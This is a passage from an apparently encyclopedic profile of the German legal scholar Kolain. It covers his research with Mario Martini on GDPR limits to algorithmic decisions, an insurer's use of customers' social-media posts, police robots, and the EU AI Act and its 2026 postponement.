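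The robots also have publicity value. The North Rhine-Westphalian police's own magazine describes Spot as an advertisement for the Innovation Lab. The cover of issue 134 (2024) of the German civil liberties journal *Bürgerrechte & Polizei/CILIP* shows the state's interior minister, Herbert Reul, inspecting a robot dog called "Herbie". It is unclear how often either state has used its robots in real operations since then.

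The FÖV continued to study police robots after Kolain left. FÖV Speyer's *The police use of robots* describes a project from January 2023 to April 2026 on the legal and ethical side of their use. The project began about three months after he started in parliament, and the institute does not name him as a member.

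## Automated decisions and the AI Act: his views on regulation

Kolain wrote most of his publications on regulating algorithms with Mario Martini during his years in Speyer, and it is hard to tell their views apart. He also helped with work that Martini published as sole author. Martini thanks Kolain and one other colleague above all in an article on controlling algorithms, which summarised a project for the Federal Ministry of Justice. Kolain also contributed heavily to the book that followed, *Blackbox Algorithmus*. These contributions show which topics he worked on, but the conclusions in both works are Martini's.

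### Five uses of algorithms

In January 2020 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published *Automatisch erlaubt?* ("Automatically permitted?"), a study by Martini, Jonas Botta, David Nink and Kolain. It examined whether European and German law would allow five uses of algorithms, most of which had attracted attention abroad. Kolain was by then co-coordinator of the programme area and, according to his author's note, had belonged to it from the start.

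| Use | Answer in January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Allocating university places | Lawful in principle, but fully automatic decisions need an explicit statute |
| Advising students on the basis of predictions | Lawful only if state university law leaves room for it and data protection law provides a ground |
| Predicting crime | Burglary forecasts for areas, without personal data, are lawful; American-style risk scores for individuals are not |
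| Supporting criminal judges | Lawful only if the software is transparent and does not bind the judge, even in practice |
| Mining social networks for companies | Lawful for information that people have clearly made public themselves; otherwise it needs consent or a weighing of interests |

The four authors' main complaint about the GDPR was that it lacks sufficiently clear rules for software that only advises a person, although such software is very important in practice. Article 22 tightly limits decisions that a machine makes alone, but a bank clerk who follows the computer's score on every loan is still formally the one who decides. The authors wanted the EU to close this gap soon, because the GDPR leaves member states little room to do it themselves.

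The Court of Justice later narrowed the gap in a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on the score. Article 22 still does not cover software whose advice people actually weigh.

### May an insurer use a customer's posts?

Martini and Kolain wrote the chapter on social networks. It opens with the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which 270,000 people took a personality test on Facebook and the app collected data on 87 million. They were more interested in ordinary businesses such as banks and insurers, which would like to know how customers live and can either search the open internet or obtain data through a network's own interfaces.

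One of their examples is an insurer that sells cover against being unable to work. Its crawler, a program that searches websites automatically, finds a forum post in which a customer calling himself "super_potato_83" describes his depression. If the insurer wanted only anonymous totals, the GDPR would not prevent it from collecting them. But it wants to know about this customer, so it needs a legal ground under Article 6, and Martini and Kolain consider three possible grounds.

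The customer could consent, but only if he knows that he is agreeing and what he is agreeing to. A clause in the small print is not enough, and posting on a platform does not give unknown companies implied permission to analyse the post.

A contract could also justify the processing, for instance if a social network passed the data on. Martini and Kolain judge this by what the network owes its user. It has to show him messages and news from his friends, and it funds this with personalised advertising. Passing his data to an insurer is not necessary for either, whatever the network and the insurer have agreed.

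The remaining ground is the insurer's own legitimate interests, which may be purely commercial. The GDPR allows processing on this ground unless the customer's interests outweigh the company's. Martini and Kolain conclude in the chapter that the company may therefore process the data when the interests weigh equally. The study's opening summary is stricter and requires the company's interests to outweigh the customer's. The chapter is closer to the wording of the GDPR.

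Depression is health data, which needs an extra justification under Article 9. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", and Martini and Kolain base a general rule on this exception. If a company may use even health data once the person has published it, it may certainly use a complaint about a hotel. Someone who posts openly therefore usually has no overriding interest in stopping the company. The rule depends on whether anyone can in fact retrieve the post, not on the audience its writer had in mind.

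On this reasoning, the insurer may probably use the post if the forum is open to everyone, but not if it is a closed group. The same reasoning applies to the other examples. An accident insurer may not raise a premium because of paragliding photos that a customer shared only with friends. A household insurer may not use what its employee learned about a customer's barbecues by joining a closed group under a false name. If a food bank volunteer posts a selfie with visitors in the background, a bank cannot treat the visitors as having published it.

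Even when the posts are public, the insurer generally has to tell the customer where it found the information. It is also not allowed to systematically combine public sources into a comprehensive profile of the customer's personality.

The chapter is less clear about posts that any member of a network can see after logging in. In a 2008 case about state investigators, the Federal Constitutional Court held that people in online forums cannot rely on others being who they claim to be. If that also applied to companies, they could read these posts under a pseudonym. Martini and Kolain are not fully persuaded, because they think people in a private chat may expect to be talking to a private person. They also would not let a company profit from breaking a network's real-name rule. It remains uncertain what a company may do if it registers honestly.

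The argument is weakest where it moves from Article 9 to the general rule. The exception only lifts the special ban on using sensitive data, and the authors note that a company still needs a ground under Article 6. If publication also settles whether the company has such a ground, there is little left to weigh, even though "super_potato_83" may have been writing for other patients and, having used a pseudonym, never published the link to his insurance policy. In July 2023, in a case about Meta, the Court of Justice read the exception more narrowly, holding that users manifestly make data public only if they have explicitly chosen to open it to an unlimited number of people, for example through their settings. This makes the insurer's case harder than it was in 2020.

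Kolain was more accommodating to companies here than he later was to the police, whose robots he did not want used on ordinary patrols. The two positions are compatible because a person crossing a filmed square has not chosen to publish anything, unlike a customer who posts openly, and because the police can order people to move on, which an insurer cannot do.

### Proposals for social networks

The chapter ends with ideas for new rules. Martini and Kolain doubt that requiring networks to offer a paid version without advertising or data collection would help much. People say they value privacy but rarely pay for it, and privacy could become a privilege of the better-off. Such a rule would at least need cheaper rates for minors and people on low incomes. Meta introduced a paid version of Facebook and Instagram without advertising in the EU in November 2023.

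They are also sceptical about paying users for their data. According to a rough estimate in the chapter, a European Facebook profile was worth about 50 euros a year. Paying users a share of that might be fair, but it would encourage them to treat their privacy as something to sell.

Martini and colleagues make two proposals in this chapter that put the burden on companies instead. The state should tax profits from passing on private data more heavily than other business profits, and everyone involved should disclose their purposes and their trade in data. Users should be able to see the profiles and predictions companies make about them. Martini and colleagues also raise the possibility of letting people write to friends on other networks, much as they can phone someone who uses a different provider. A user could then leave Facebook without losing those contacts.

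In 2021 Kolain and Martini wrote again about control over data, in an article with three other authors. Its title, "Datenhoheit", roughly means "sovereignty over data". The term is hard to define legally because ownership in German civil law covers physical objects, not data.

### The AI Act and the podcast interview

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the final law covers much of what the study had described as poorly regulated. Its high-risk category includes many systems that decide on university admission, assess an individual's creditworthiness or help judges apply the law. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, these rules can apply when a person makes the final decision, although there are exceptions for minor preparatory tasks. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively, and must take account of people's tendency to trust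 computers too readily. The Act addresses the study's main complaint, but there is no evidence that the study influenced it.

The AI Act would change little for "super_potato_83". The Act lists systems used for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, and it is debatable whether this includes insurance against being unable to work. It does not list systems for household insurance, as in the barbecue example. Even for a listed system, the Act mainly governs how companies build, test and supervise it. The GDPR still determines whether they may take the data from a social network.

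Kolain discussed the Act in November 2023 with Alan Pentz, the host of *AI, Government, and the Future*. The announcement lists the topics as the history of AI regulation in the EU, the Act's effect on innovation, and the importance of safety and transparency in AI products. This suggests that Kolain considered safety and transparency important, but the publisher wrote the announcement. It does not include his views on whether the Act would slow companies down or on which duties he would have changed.

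At the time of the interview, some feared that opposition from the German, French and Italian governments could still stop the Act, according to Verfassungsblog (2024), a German blog on constitutional law. The Greens, whom Kolain was advising, were then part of the German government.

### Events and the RAILS blog

Three weeks after the podcast, on 30 November 2023, Kolain organised a webinar on facial recognition in law enforcement. RAILS lists Gizem Gültekin-Várkonyi, a legal scholar at the University of Szeged in Hungary, as the speaker. This was one of the most disputed topics in the negotiations on the Act, which ended about a week later. The final text generally bans police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places. Member states may allow exceptions, such as searching for missing people, preventing an imminent attack or finding suspects in certain serious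 crimes.

RAILS also brought We Robot, the conference where Kolain had spoken in 2022, to Berlin. According to RAILS's *WeRobot 2026*, the meeting from 23 to 25 April 2026 was the conference's first full European edition and focused on comparing how countries regulate AI and robots. RAILS announced Kolain as the host of a lead-up webinar on 13 April.

His guest was Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who argues, with Jessica Silbey, that AI by its nature damages the institutions on which democracy depends, including courts, universities and the press. They think it erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another. Their criticism is much more sweeping than anything in Kolain's signed work. If they are right, checking AI systems one at a time, as the AI Act does, will miss much of the harm, because a system can pass every test and still leave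 a university with less expertise. The invitation shows that Kolain found the argument worth discussing, but it doesn't show that he agreed with it.

The same caution applies to the RAILS blog, which he edits with Martin Ebers. In one post, the author describes a considerable bureaucratic burden for companies that provide or use AI. Another post, on data protection, includes a warning that the Act could create parallel enforcement structures. It is unclear whether Kolain himself has written a post about the Act.

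### Too heavy or too weak?

The complaint about bureaucracy has had more political success. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package that would make the Act more flexible, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. On 7 May 2026 the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission reached a political agreement to postpone the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The EU had not yet formally adopted the change when Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) appeared.

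One practical reason for a delay is that companies need to know what the rules require. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) reported that the Commission was still consulting on its guidelines for classifying high-risk systems until 23 June 2026. Technical standards are another difficulty, and Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* discusses how complex they are, how long they take and who gets a say in them. Kolain knows the last problem first-hand from representing consumers on blockchain standards committees.

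His signed work does not really answer the objection about innovation. In 2020 he and Martini proposed disclosure duties that would also cost companies money, without estimating how much. In his introduction to their study, Martini suggests that products people trust could give Europe a commercial advantage. That is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but a small firm has to pay for compliance long before customers trust it.

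Kolain's earlier work gives more support to the opposite objection, that the Act protects people too weakly. Critics of the 2021 draft worried about poor enforcement and feared that uniform European rules would stop member states from passing stricter ones. The 2020 study had described how the GDPR limits national lawmakers. If the EU sets a low standard, or postpones a high one, a national parliament can do little about it. Under the May 2026 agreement, people refused a bank loan because of a score will have to rely mainly on the GDPR until the end of 2027.

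The Act requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out AI systems under an authority's guidance. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency, the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse ran a pilot, described in the *Abschlussbericht KI-Reallabor* (Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation des Landes Hessen, 2026). It makes sense to involve the two federal bodies, since the government wants the Network Agency to be the main supervisor under the Act, while the data protection authorities continue to enforce the GDPR. The original deadline for the sandboxes was August 2026, but the May agreement extends it. The German implementing bill, known as the KI-MIG, was still before the Bundestag in March 2026.
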